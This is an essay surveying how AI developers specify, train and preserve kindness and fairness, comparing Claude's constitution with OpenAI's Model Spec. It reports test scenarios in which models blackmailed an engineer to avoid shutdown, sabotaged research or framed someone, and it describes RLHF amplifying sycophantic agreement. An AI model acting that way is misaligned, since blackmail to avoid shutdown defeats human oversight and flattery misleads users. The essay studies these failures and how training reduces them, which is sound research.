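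One such process is the choice Rawls imagined, in which people choose from behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own position, so they can't favour themselves. Someone who doesn't know whether they will be the son or the mother, or whether the mother would want the truth, has reason to choose a rule that the chatbot help find out what she wants to know before it leaves anything out. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would also want AI to be safe. He suggests more tentatively that they would want to keep opportunities for human control and avoid large gaps between those who gain and those who lose.

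*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) tested this in experiments with 2,508 participants, who chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who didn't know whether they would be well or badly placed in the group were more likely to have the assistant give priority to the worst-off, and more often gave fairness as their reason. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position. That stability matters because a principle won't settle many disputes if people abandon it when it disadvantages them.

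Deciding how to divide help within a group is simpler than deciding what a dying mother should be told. Someone who believes that families should make such decisions together may reject a rule that gives the mother's wishes the final say. People in the experiments made actual choices, but a developer who asks what people would choose behind a veil has to imagine the answer, and may imagine people like himself. Gabriel judges a process partly by whether it gives concrete guidance, includes everyone willing to cooperate, and leads to principles that people still endorse after seeing them in practice. An imagined agreement can't meet the last criterion until someone asks people who have lived with those principles whether they still endorse them.

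Reaching real agreement takes time, but a chatbot has to answer in seconds. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine, Franklin and colleagues, suggests that an AI system could approximate the agreement people would reach. It would follow an established rule in ordinary cases and spend more effort working out what each party could accept when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. The system's guess about what people would accept then needs checking against what they say, and public surveys and religious advisers can again help with this.

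### Whether consultation makes the choice legitimate

A company that has consulted theologians and a thousand members of the public still selected them, decided what to ask, and kept the power to ignore the answers, so its choices may only appear to have their authority. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that gathering opinions from a crowd, training on human ratings and writing a constitution all fall short where people reasonably disagree about morality. They argue that these methods neither give a controversial answer enough political legitimacy nor give people enough reason to think it correct.

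Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks elected legislatures express the will of the people far better than a focus group or a panel of experts. But he adds that American democracy wouldn't be enough, because these systems affect people all over the world. He also warns that a government with sole control of powerful AI would itself be dangerous. He compares the role he has in mind for government to that of the FDA, which regulates medicines but doesn't make them. A legislature could similarly require companies to publish their specifications and limit what they contain, without writing them itself.

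Until legislatures act, companies have to make some choice, and a company that consults nobody has even less claim to legitimacy. Consultation is defensible as a source of evidence. If most Hindu and Catholic advisers object to how a model talks about death, the company has learned something it needed to know, but the advisers' participation doesn't mean that Hindus and Catholics have consented to the result. To avoid presenting evidence as consent, a company should publish how it chose the participants, what they recommended, and which recommendations it rejected and why.

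## Writing the values into a model's specification

Once a company has decided what it means by kindness and fairness, it must write this down in a form that can shape a model. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that this specification matters more for creating and grading training data than as instructions to the model.

Carlsmith thinks a specification would ideally cover every behaviour of interest and every model, including those a company uses only internally. Claude's constitution falls short of this because Anthropic wrote it for its mainline models. Carlsmith would also like a specification to make the model's behaviour largely predictable, though he expects limits to that. The writer's main choice is how much to rely on rules and how much on the model's judgment, and how predictable the model can be depends on that choice.

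### Rules or judgment

Suppose a writer worries that a chatbot sides with its users against people who aren't there to answer. She could write a rule: "Never say who was right in a dispute between the user and someone absent." Or she could ask for judgment: "Be supportive, and remember that you have heard only one side."

Askell and Carlsmith write that rules let people know in advance what the model will do, spot violations easily, and avoid relying on the model's good sense, and that rules also make the model harder to manipulate. A tester could check ten thousand replies against a rule with little dispute about which ones broke it. A user who leaves out awkward details would gain nothing, because the model would give the same answer with or without them.

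The rule fails when a woman writes that her husband hit her because dinner was late, and asks whether he was right. The answer is no, but a model that followed the rule would withhold it. The rule's writer can add exceptions for violence, for threats, and for a landlord who unlawfully keeps a deposit. If McDowell was right about words like "kind", the list of exceptions will never be complete. A model with good judgment could handle all these cases without such a list. But two testers may disagree about whether its reply was supportive enough, and the company can't tell users exactly what to expect.

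Askell and Carlsmith think clear rules make the most sense where mistakes would be very harmful, where the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Elsewhere they generally prefer judgment. They compare Claude to an experienced professional, whom we trust to act without a checklist, and they expect judgment and a few well-explained rules to carry over better to new situations.

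Kindness depends more on judgment than fairness does. What is kind varies so much with the person and the moment that a rule soon goes wrong. Fairness, in the sense of treating like cases alike, benefits from rules because a rule gives two people in the same position the same answer, which a model that judges each conversation afresh may not do. If a specification relies on judgment for both values, developers need to check consistency separately, for example by testing whether the model's answer changes when only the person's name does.

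A specification can also use options between a strict rule and full discretion. A *default* is a rule that applies until someone with the authority to change it does so. A list of factors gives the model things to consider without fixing how much each one counts. Askell and Carlsmith list eight factors for assessing possible harms, including how likely and how reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and how vulnerable they are. Anthropic and OpenAI use all of these approaches, but in different proportions.

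### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026. It sets four priorities for Claude, in this order: to be broadly safe, which means not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI; to be broadly ethical; to follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines; and to be genuinely helpful. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to weigh these "holistically", so that higher priorities generally dominate lower ones, but the lower ones are more than tie-breakers. A slight ethical worry therefore needn't rule out a request that would help someone a great deal.

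Seven hard constraints are exempt from this weighing. Claude must never, for instance, seriously help anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, attack critical infrastructure, or produce sexual material involving children. No instruction or argument can lift these constraints, and Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to become more suspicious when it hears a persuasive case for crossing one. The constraints limit what Claude does and don't give it goals to pursue, so it can always comply with all of them by refusing. Kindness could not be one of these constraints, because refusing to help is often unkind.

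The constitution mostly expresses kindness as "care". Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to help because it cares about the people it works with and about humanity as a whole. This is close to Aristotle's definition of kindness as helping someone for their own sake. They don't want Claude to value helpfulness for its own sake, because they fear that would make it obsequious. When Claude takes on a task, it should consider what the person is asking for, the goal behind the request, the standards they would take for granted, their right to decide, and their long-term wellbeing.

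Fairness gets less explanation. "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" is one of fourteen values that Claude may have to weigh when a request could do harm. The list, which is in no particular order, also includes privacy, creativity, the rule of law and the welfare of animals. Askell and Carlsmith don't define fair treatment. They develop even-handedness between political opinions more than any other kind of fairness. They also ask whether people seek power by methods widely recognised as fair, and they tell Claude not to help a deployer discriminate illegally against users. The housing office in the earlier example couldn't tell from any of this whether to equalise error rates or predictive values.

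Anthropic's more specific guidelines might fill such gaps, but the company doesn't promise to publish all of them. The order of the four priorities doesn't settle conflicts between kindness and fairness either, because fair treatment and care for the person Claude is talking to both belong to ethics, which ranks above helpfulness.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundation is *faithfulness to human intent*, which means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. *Harm minimisation* means respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. *Honesty and transparency* covers what the model knows, does and is unsure of. *Human agency* means leaving people better able to think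 things through and make their own decisions. *Care* means considering the situation of everyone the model's work affects, respecting the relevant social and professional norms, and being dependable.

A chain of command determines which instruction the model follows when two conflict. OpenAI's root-level principles come first, then the instructions of deploying businesses (which OpenAI calls "developers"), then those of users. If a tutoring company restricts its chatbot to schoolwork and a pupil asks for film recommendations, the chatbot follows the company's instruction. If the pupil asks for shorter answers, it gives them, because no higher-ranking instruction forbids it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec consists of defaults that businesses and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

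The level of a principle can matter as much as its wording. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a user can explicitly override a user-level principle, while a guideline gives way even to what the context implies. In October, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling the side effects of the model's actions from root level to user level. Users can now waive it, though they may have had much the same freedom before.

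OpenAI defended the chain of command in *Our approach to the Model Spec* in March 2026, before the revision. It said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. It argued that if models obeyed only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Many people who distrust a company's moral views will find this reassuring. But someone still has to decide what goes into the root-level principles, and a model that defers to its user already reflects a position on how much other people count.

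The October revision leaves more to the model's judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to act well when their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz nevertheless finds the new Spec similar in philosophy to the old one. He describes it as principles and rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Both descriptions can be right, because OpenAI is asking for better judgment mainly about what people want, while Anthropic also asks for judgment about what is good.

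OpenAI's Model Spec used to mention kindness by name. Its first draft, from 2024, included the default "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate", which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In October 2026 OpenAI removed or cut back passages about kindness and loving humanity, along with most of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a style, and he would have given it a higher place.

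The new value of care still preserves part of what was lost. It includes attention to people's circumstances and dependable work, which correspond to attentiveness and competence in Tronto's account, but it doesn't require the model to wish anyone well. Developers who think only conduct matters will see little loss in that, while those who think the purpose behind a rule affects how a model behaves in new situations have more reason to agree with Mowshowitz.

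Fairness isn't one of the five values, but it can be included through care for "those affected", the norms the model should follow, and a default of approaching questions objectively.

| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | Four priorities, ranked but weighed together | Five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation |
| Conflicting instructions | Different degrees of trust for Anthropic, deployers and users | A chain of command from OpenAI to deployers to users |
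| What no user can switch off | Seven hard constraints | Root-level principles |
| Main form of kindness | Care for users and everyone else affected | Care, and support for people's own choices |
| Main form of fairness | One of fourteen unranked values; political even-handedness | Objectivity by default; attention to those affected |

### A quarrel with one person absent

A man has spent Saturday alone, clearing out his late mother's flat. His sister had promised to help but texted at noon that she wasn't coming. He rang her, called her selfish while her children could hear, and hung up. That evening he tells a chatbot all this and asks it to say he was right. He is tired and grieving, so kindness seems to call for a yes. But his sister isn't there to explain why she stayed away, so a yes may be unfair to her.

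Under Claude's constitution, much depends on what he is asking for. Its honesty norms cover only sincere assertions, not performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. Claude wouldn't breach these norms by lying to a user who had asked it to lie. If the man says, "I know I was probably out of order, but just tell me I was right," honesty alone doesn't forbid Claude to play along. But most people who ask to be told they were right want to believe the answer. If he does too, Claude should agree only if it thinks he was right, and with no more confidence than a one-sided account supports.

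If he is asking sincerely, kindness and fairness conflict less than they seemed to. The constitution rules out both empty validation and a vague answer meant to placate him. Claude could tell him that he had reason to be angry about being left with the work, that shouting at his sister in front of her children was hard on them, and that it doesn't know why she stayed away. That answer would also show care for him, since Askell and Carlsmith regard flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and honesty and support for real relationships as signs of care. The studies of flattering chatbots also give some reason to think a plain yes would make him less willing to apologise.

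It is less clear what Claude should volunteer. The man has asked only for a verdict. Claude could also defend his sister by suggesting that a child may have been ill, or that she couldn't face the flat. But Claude has only a weak duty to offer information, and Askell and Carlsmith don't want it to moralise at people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

The constitution distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should give weight to from people whose interests it should give weight to, and his sister is only in the second group. "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" includes her, but it doesn't settle whether Claude should argue her side or just avoid condemning her without hearing from her. The closest guidance concerns negotiations, where Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. By analogy, Claude needn't argue for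 the sister, although she can't speak for herself as the other side in a negotiation can.

Under OpenAI's Spec, the model is objective by default. A user may explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer that he wants this merely from what it thinks he would like to hear. An injured tone alone wouldn't justify taking the man's side, but he asked outright. It's unclear whether "tell me I was right" is a request for a perspective or a question that deserves an objective answer. If it's a request for a perspective, a user can switch off the protection against flattery by asking to be flattered. Even then, the model has to be truthful about what it knows, and it knows only his account. It could set out the best case for him if it made clear that it was doing so.

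The Spec also has a similar example, quoted by Mowshowitz, of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help him think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as a decision he has made. In the quarrel, the model could ask how he wants things to be with his sister next week, but it shouldn't decide that he "really" wants to make up with her and steer him towards it. The Spec explains this respectful form of kindness better than it explains what the model owes his sister.

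Care requires the model to consider the circumstances of a third party whom its answer may affect. But the chain of command ranks instructions, and the third party hasn't given any. Calling faithfulness the foundation suggests that the user comes first, but it doesn't establish how far the user's wishes should give way when granting them would wrong someone else.

OpenAI's new guidance on memory complicates the case further. Suppose the man mentioned a month ago that his sister was being treated for depression. That might explain Saturday, and taking it into account would be fairer to her. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German technology site, describes the relevant principles. The model shouldn't use something merely because it remembers it, and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date or misunderstood. The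 model should also distinguish what the user told it from what it has inferred. So it might ask whether his sister has been well lately, but it shouldn't state that depression kept her at home.

A short worked case could fill the gap in either document. In a dispute with someone absent, the model should consider whether anything that person might say could change the verdict. Nothing the violent husband could say would justify hitting his wife over a late dinner, so the model should answer her plainly. The sister's explanation could change the verdict a great deal, so the model should say which complaints the man's account supports, avoid presenting guesses about her motives as fact, and mention once that it has heard only one side. It should not defend her unless he asks.

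Developers could test this by also writing the sister's account and sending each version in a separate conversation. If the model tells him he was right to shout but tells her he was wrong to, it is agreeing with whoever is typing.

### How researchers look for gaps

A careful reader can find a gap like this by thinking through one quarrel, but a long specification may have thousands. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with more than 3,000 values, such as honesty or efficiency, that earlier research had identified in Claude's conversations. They paired these values and had a language model write requests in which serving one value meant sacrificing some of the other, which produced more than 300,000 scenarios. They then gave the scenarios to twelve leading models from Anthropic,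 OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each reply favoured either value.

The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, nearly a quarter of the total. The researchers had looked for conflicts, so this isn't the rate at which models disagree in ordinary use. Disagreement between companies' models also doesn't prove that a specification is unclear, since the companies may want different things. The researchers therefore checked replies from OpenAI's models against the Model Spec then in force. Scenarios in which all of OpenAI's models broke the Spec were 5 to 13 times as common where the twelve models disagreed strongly. The causes included principles that contradicted each other and ambiguous wording.

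The graders also had trouble. Three AI models judged whether replies complied with the Spec, and they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a version of kappa for more than two graders. The two imaginary clinicians who judged kindness earlier reached 0.56. Some of the disagreement may come from weaknesses in the graders, but some probably comes from the Spec's wording. This is a problem for any company that uses its specification to grade training answers, because the model will learn from verdicts that depend on which grader it got.

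Since then, OpenAI has revised its Spec and Anthropic has replaced its constitution, so the figures don't describe the current documents. The method still works on any specification, but it finds only the gaps that make models behave differently. If all twelve models told the grieving man he was right, the test would record perfect agreement. A developer worried about fairness to absent people therefore also needs tests with a known right answer, or pairs of accounts like the brother's and the sister's.

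### Easy examples and undefined values

Specifications use examples to show what their principles mean. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October Spec is that many of its added examples have "overdetermined answers", in which every consideration favours the same reply. A model or a reader can't learn from such an example what to do when considerations conflict.

Two of the examples in KIberblick seem open to this criticism. In one, an AI agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. In the other, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and it mustn't reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. Hardly anyone would want the opposite in either case. The second becomes hard if she asks for a message explaining why she can't work with a certain solvent this month. Her pregnancy is the best reason she could give, and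 a vague excuse may not be enough to get her moved. The model should probably ask her whether to mention it. An example could explain why, and what the model should do if she had told it to send the message without checking back.

Easy examples settle the clear cases, and if a model gets one wrong, nobody can blame the wording. But a specification made up mostly of them leaves the difficult decisions to whoever grades the training answers, and the public never sees what they decided.

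The constitution discusses at least one hard case at length, in which Claude discovers during a task that the business it is working for is running a fraud that will harm thousands of people. Askell and Carlsmith first give the argument for intervening, which is that the harm is severe and Claude knows about it. Then they give reasons for caution. Claude may lack context that would explain what it saw, it often can't verify the evidence or consult a colleague, somebody may have staged the situation to provoke it, and it could repeat a mistake across many conversations. They conclude that Claude should normally raise concerns or decline to continue, rather than take more drastic steps on its own. Because they explain their reasoning, a reader who thinks Claude should report the fraud at once can see which step to dispute.

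The opposite complaint about the constitution is that it names few definite values. Askell and Carlsmith write that by good values they mean care and ethical motivation, combined with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". A company could defend almost any reply as the result of weighing fourteen unranked values.

This is less true of honesty, which the constitution divides into seven properties and treats as almost absolute. A single definition of fairness wouldn't have served Claude well either, because fairness in ranking tenants differs from fairness in discussing rent control. The complaint is stronger for fairness between individuals, which the constitution doesn't define and illustrates with few cases. Carlsmith himself thinks a published specification should let people tell whether a company intended a given behaviour. If Claude ranked two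 equally needy families differently because one wrote a more moving letter, a reader of the constitution couldn't be sure whether Anthropic intended it.

Both companies have also included their own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year before the revision, listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims. Askell and Carlsmith likewise tell Claude to be cautious about harm to Anthropic, but not to favour the company otherwise when it helps people. That second instruction requires fairness, and outsiders can check whether Claude follows it. For example, they could ask Claude to compare an Anthropic product with a competitor's, then swap the names and see whether it still prefers the same product.

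Carlsmith suggests thinking of a constitution more as a guide to raising the model than as a law the model obeys. This helps explain why Anthropic defines so little. Parents usually teach fairness by explaining particular cases rather than by defining it. They tell a child why her brother gets the bigger slice today, and why she can't change the rules of a game when she is losing. But teaching this way takes many cases, and the constitution contains few about fairness between people. Anthropic could publish more of them without giving up its preference for judgment.

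## Training the values in and keeping them there

A specification affects a model only through training. Developers usually combine several methods to train a model to follow it. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on documents about its constitution and on sample answers, and rewards good conduct in simulated tasks. Each method can go wrong in its own way, and later training can undo what earlier training achieved.

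### Learning from people's ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use raters' choices between pairs of replies to train a second model, the reward model, which can then score millions of new replies without asking anyone. To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

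Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for replies A and B. If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts that half the raters will choose A. The more A's reward exceeds B's, the closer the prediction gets to 100%.

The grieving man who shouted at his sister asked a chatbot to say he was right. In reply A, the chatbot tells him he was. In reply B, it says that he had reason to be angry, but that it has heard only his side. If 60% of raters choose A, the formula makes A's reward higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The reward model now scores flattery slightly higher, although nobody asked for that.

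Developers then adjust the chatbot to earn more reward, while a penalty limits how far it moves from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this step enlarges a small preference. Suppose the original model gives reply A 30% of the time and reply B otherwise, so the odds of A against B are 3 to 7. In the ideal case, training multiplies those odds by e^(β(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward for each reply and β measures how hard the developers push for reward.

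| Pressure for reward (β) | Share of replies that take his side |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 96% |

Two fifths of the raters preferred the more balanced reply, but under strong training pressure hardly any users would see it. Real training only approximates this arithmetic, but it shifts replies in the same direction.

Even when raters prefer flattery in most comparisons, the reward may not favour it. Under weak optimisation pressure, the result depends on the average log-odds across all comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one, so a few lopsided results can outweigh many narrow ones. Suppose raters favour flattery by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons, but reject it by 99 to 1 in a tenth, where it is grotesque. The average is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours frankness. Under strong optimisation pressure,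 the highest-scoring replies matter most, so a few flattering ones with exceptional scores could reverse the result.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 replies to each question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored the endorsements higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches made agreement more common on those questions and made answers more truthful on the rest. Training on ratings can therefore reduce flattery as well as increase it, depending on the question.

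The underlying bias towards agreement comes from the people who rate replies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who examined existing ratings and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the reply. If they are right, ratings from a thumbs-up button inside a chatbot are worse training data than ratings from independent raters, but they haven't tested this.

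They also derive a correction, which subtracts some reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement and someone who knows that the belief is false. In the quarrel, only the sister knows why she stayed away, so penalizing agreement there would teach the model to contradict people who were right.

Even unbiased ratings don't record why a rater preferred one reply to another. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a single choice can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. A rater might choose reply B because it is honest, because it is shorter, or because of her own experience with a brother who shouts. Ratings also contain very little information about fairness. A reward model can learn that B is a good answer to the brother who asked without learning that his sister should get a matching one.

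### Revising answers against written principles

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022 to replace many of the human ratings with written principles. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes how a model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles, and how feedback from AI then reinforces them. Asked about the quarrel, the model might first tell the man he was right. Developers would then show it a principle about fairness to absent people and ask where its answer falls short. The model would rewrite the answer, and developers would train it on the new version. Later, a model would compare pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices would replace the raters'.

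A company can change the values it trains for by editing the text, and it can show the text to outsiders. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for methods like this, because the raters' bias toward agreement doesn't carry over into the rules. But the model applying the rules may already have that bias. If it equates support with taking the man's side, it will approve the flattering answer under any principle that calls for support.

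The principles also need a useful level of detail. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2023) tested this by training models on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it well enough to become harmless assistants with no stated interest in power, but longer lists of specific principles still gave better control over particular harms. Those models are now very old, and the study focused more on avoiding harm than on kindness. Still, it suggests that a broad principle could make a model generally considerate, but that developers might also need a specific one about people who aren't in the conversation.

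Character training applies the same method to a model's whole personality. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They trained three freely downloadable models on 11 personas, using constitutional AI and artificial texts in which the model reflects on itself. This shaped the models more effectively than giving them standing instructions or directly altering their internal activity. The personas included a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. Since the method can instil bad values as well as good ones, a developer can't conclude from its success that the values were good.

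### Reasoning from the specification

A model can also learn to think about the specification before it answers, as in deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in December 2024. Developers give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant rules, and have it work out how the rules apply before answering. Another model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the developers keep the best. They then delete the rules from the request and train the model on the reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. In a final stage, the grader's scores serve as the reward.

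This method suits specific rules, such as which details about weapons a model may discuss. It works less well where the text gives the model little to reason from, as with fairness between individuals in Claude's constitution. It also depends on AI graders, which agreed only moderately about an earlier Model Spec.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) observes that language models often fail to follow principles they have stated themselves, and it tries to close this gap in two ways. "Behaviour training" changes what a model does so that it fits the stated principle. "Explanation training" changes the statement so that it predicts what the model does. Suppose a model says it tells users when they are wrong, but mostly agrees with them. After explanation training, it would still mostly agree with them, but it would say so. That would help someone monitoring the model, but it would not make the model any kinder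 to users. A developer who reports that a model has become more consistent should therefore say whether the model's behaviour or its stated principle changed.

### Teaching the reasons

*Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the constitution, presents the document's thorough explanation of its reasons as one of its strengths. The best evidence that explaining reasons helps comes from the company's own experiments. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models. In a fictional test, an AI system managing a company's email discovers that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes blackmailed him. In two similar tests, models could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

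Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the existing safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, hadn't covered situations where the model acts through software tools. Without guidance, the model apparently treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems do in science fiction. It misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

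The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved across the three tests. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them, with ethical reasoning in the answer | 29 million | About 3% |
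| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples in the second row all show the model doing the right thing in situations much like the test, but training on them helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasons for the model's behavior helped far more. The last row is the most striking because the model isn't tempted at all in those examples. Instead, it gives thoughtful advice to a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Kutasov and colleagues built this set from ambiguous cases, unlike the overdetermined examples that Mowshowitz criticised in OpenAI's new Spec.

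To make each example, they had Claude write a user's dilemma based on a section of the constitution, improve it, draft an answer, and then rewrite the answer using that section. When they skipped improving the dilemma, misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite, it was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. So most of the reduction came from the old step of revising an answer against a text, probably because this text gave reasons.

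The ethical reasoning probably made the difference, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of everything else that makes an answer good. To produce the answers with ethical reasoning, the researchers instructed the model to be deeply opposed to deception, to work within established rules and to leave final decisions to people. Those answers may have differed from the plain ones in tone and care as well as in explanation.

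The advice set also had the advantage of not resembling the test. A model trained on scenarios similar to a test may learn little beyond how to pass it. Such training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but a company that checked only that rate would have missed that the model misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training.

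The researchers also trained models on documents before any training on chats. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories in which an AI system behaves admirably. Stories can explain why a character makes a decision, which a transcript of a conversation usually can't. Together, the two kinds of documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments, though none of the stories was about blackmail. Documents taught the constitution's content better than chats that contained the same information. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what made the stories work. They had written many of them to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but stories about any AI system that is kind and ethical might have worked as well.

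These results concern blackmail, sabotage and framing, so the percentages may not carry over to kindness, such as telling a grieving man the truth gently. The method is easy to try, though. A developer could write a few thousand requests for advice in which an absent person has a stake, have a model rewrite each answer to explain why one account of a quarrel isn't enough, and train on the rewritten answers. The test should then use a quite different task, such as having an AI agent sort complaints between flatmates. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and they warn that explaining reasons won't stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

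### Compassion lost to helpfulness training

A model that has learned a value may not keep it, because companies go on training it for other things. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested this in June 2026, using compassion towards animals as the value. They started with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. It had already been trained on 3,000 artificial texts about animals' interests during "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and post-training. They then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 examples of programming. An AI judge scored the models' answers on ANIMA, a test of moral reasoning about animals.

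| Training after the compassion texts | English questions | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Programming | 65.2% | 48.6% |

One question came from a farmer whose land was overrun with several hundred wild horses. The model trained for helpfulness recommended culling and fencing, gave a price per head, and didn't mention that horses can suffer. The model trained on programming also said culling was possibly the most effective immediate measure, but it discussed how hard it is to kill the animals humanely and suggested fertility control and adoption. All the later training was in English, so the losses in other languages suggest that the training changed more than English phrasing.

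Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness examples interfere with compassion because both involve opinions and advice, whereas code mostly doesn't. That is plausible, but they didn't look inside the model to check, and they only partly exclude a simpler explanation, that the helpfulness training may have made the model worse overall. The helpfulness examples came from Dolly, a dataset with known errors and badly written answers. On ANIMA's control questions, the model trained on Dolly scored 22%, compared with 56% before the training and 78% for the programming model. Its reply to someone exhausted by a grandmother with dementia included a dubious-looking statistic and the advice to try "gently re-expressing connections adversely", which is incoherent more than it is uncompassionate.

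To answer this objection, the researchers repeated the comparison using reinforcement learning and a different set of helpfulness examples. Compassion again fell further after helpfulness training (to 15.4%) than after programming training (to 30.3%). But the two copies differed in their reward models as well as in the subject of their training. The programming copy also lost half its original score, so training on code isn't a safe way to preserve a value.

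The paper is poor evidence for its broader claim that helpfulness training damages moral reasoning in general. On MORU, a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty, the helpfulness model scored 25.5 percentage points below the programming model on English questions. In another run that added Malay and Hindi, the overall gap disappeared. Seawell and colleagues attribute this mostly to weak answers in Hindi. But the gap on the English questions in that run was only 2.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and weak Hindi answers can't explain that. The study is still decent evidence that one unusual value faded in one small model.

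In *Teaching Claude Why*, the benefits of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning and even grew. The apparent conflict with the Llama experiment probably comes from differences in the later training. Kutasov and colleagues followed the documents with harmlessness training, which reinforced the same values, while the later examples in the Llama experiment had nothing to do with animals. Seawell and colleagues also cite research in which texts about well-behaved AI cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%, but post-training then weakened the effect.

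If this is right, the values most at risk are those that users seldom ask for. Users constantly ask chatbots for help but rarely ask them to be fair to someone absent, such as a sister. A developer can check for this loss by running the same test, such as the brother's and the sister's paired accounts, after every stage of training. If the model treats the two alike after training on the constitution documents but not after helpfulness training, the wording of the specification isn't the cause, and the developer should add cases with absent people to the helpfulness examples. Seawell and colleagues suggest the equivalent for animals, though they haven't tried it.

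### Losing the ability to take another view

Training can also succeed too well. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer studied what happens to the views that a model was not trained to favour. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural scales, such as individualism and collectivism. For each scale, they trained one copy of each model (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) towards one end and another copy towards the other. They left all the questions about work and family out of the training to see whether the effects spread to new subjects.

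The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. This was the goal of the training, and a company may have good reasons to want a particular default. Unexpectedly, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. At first they could follow either view on request, but with more training they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever view the instructions described. Their ability to follow either view lasted longer when they answered in their own words, but eventually it declined there too.

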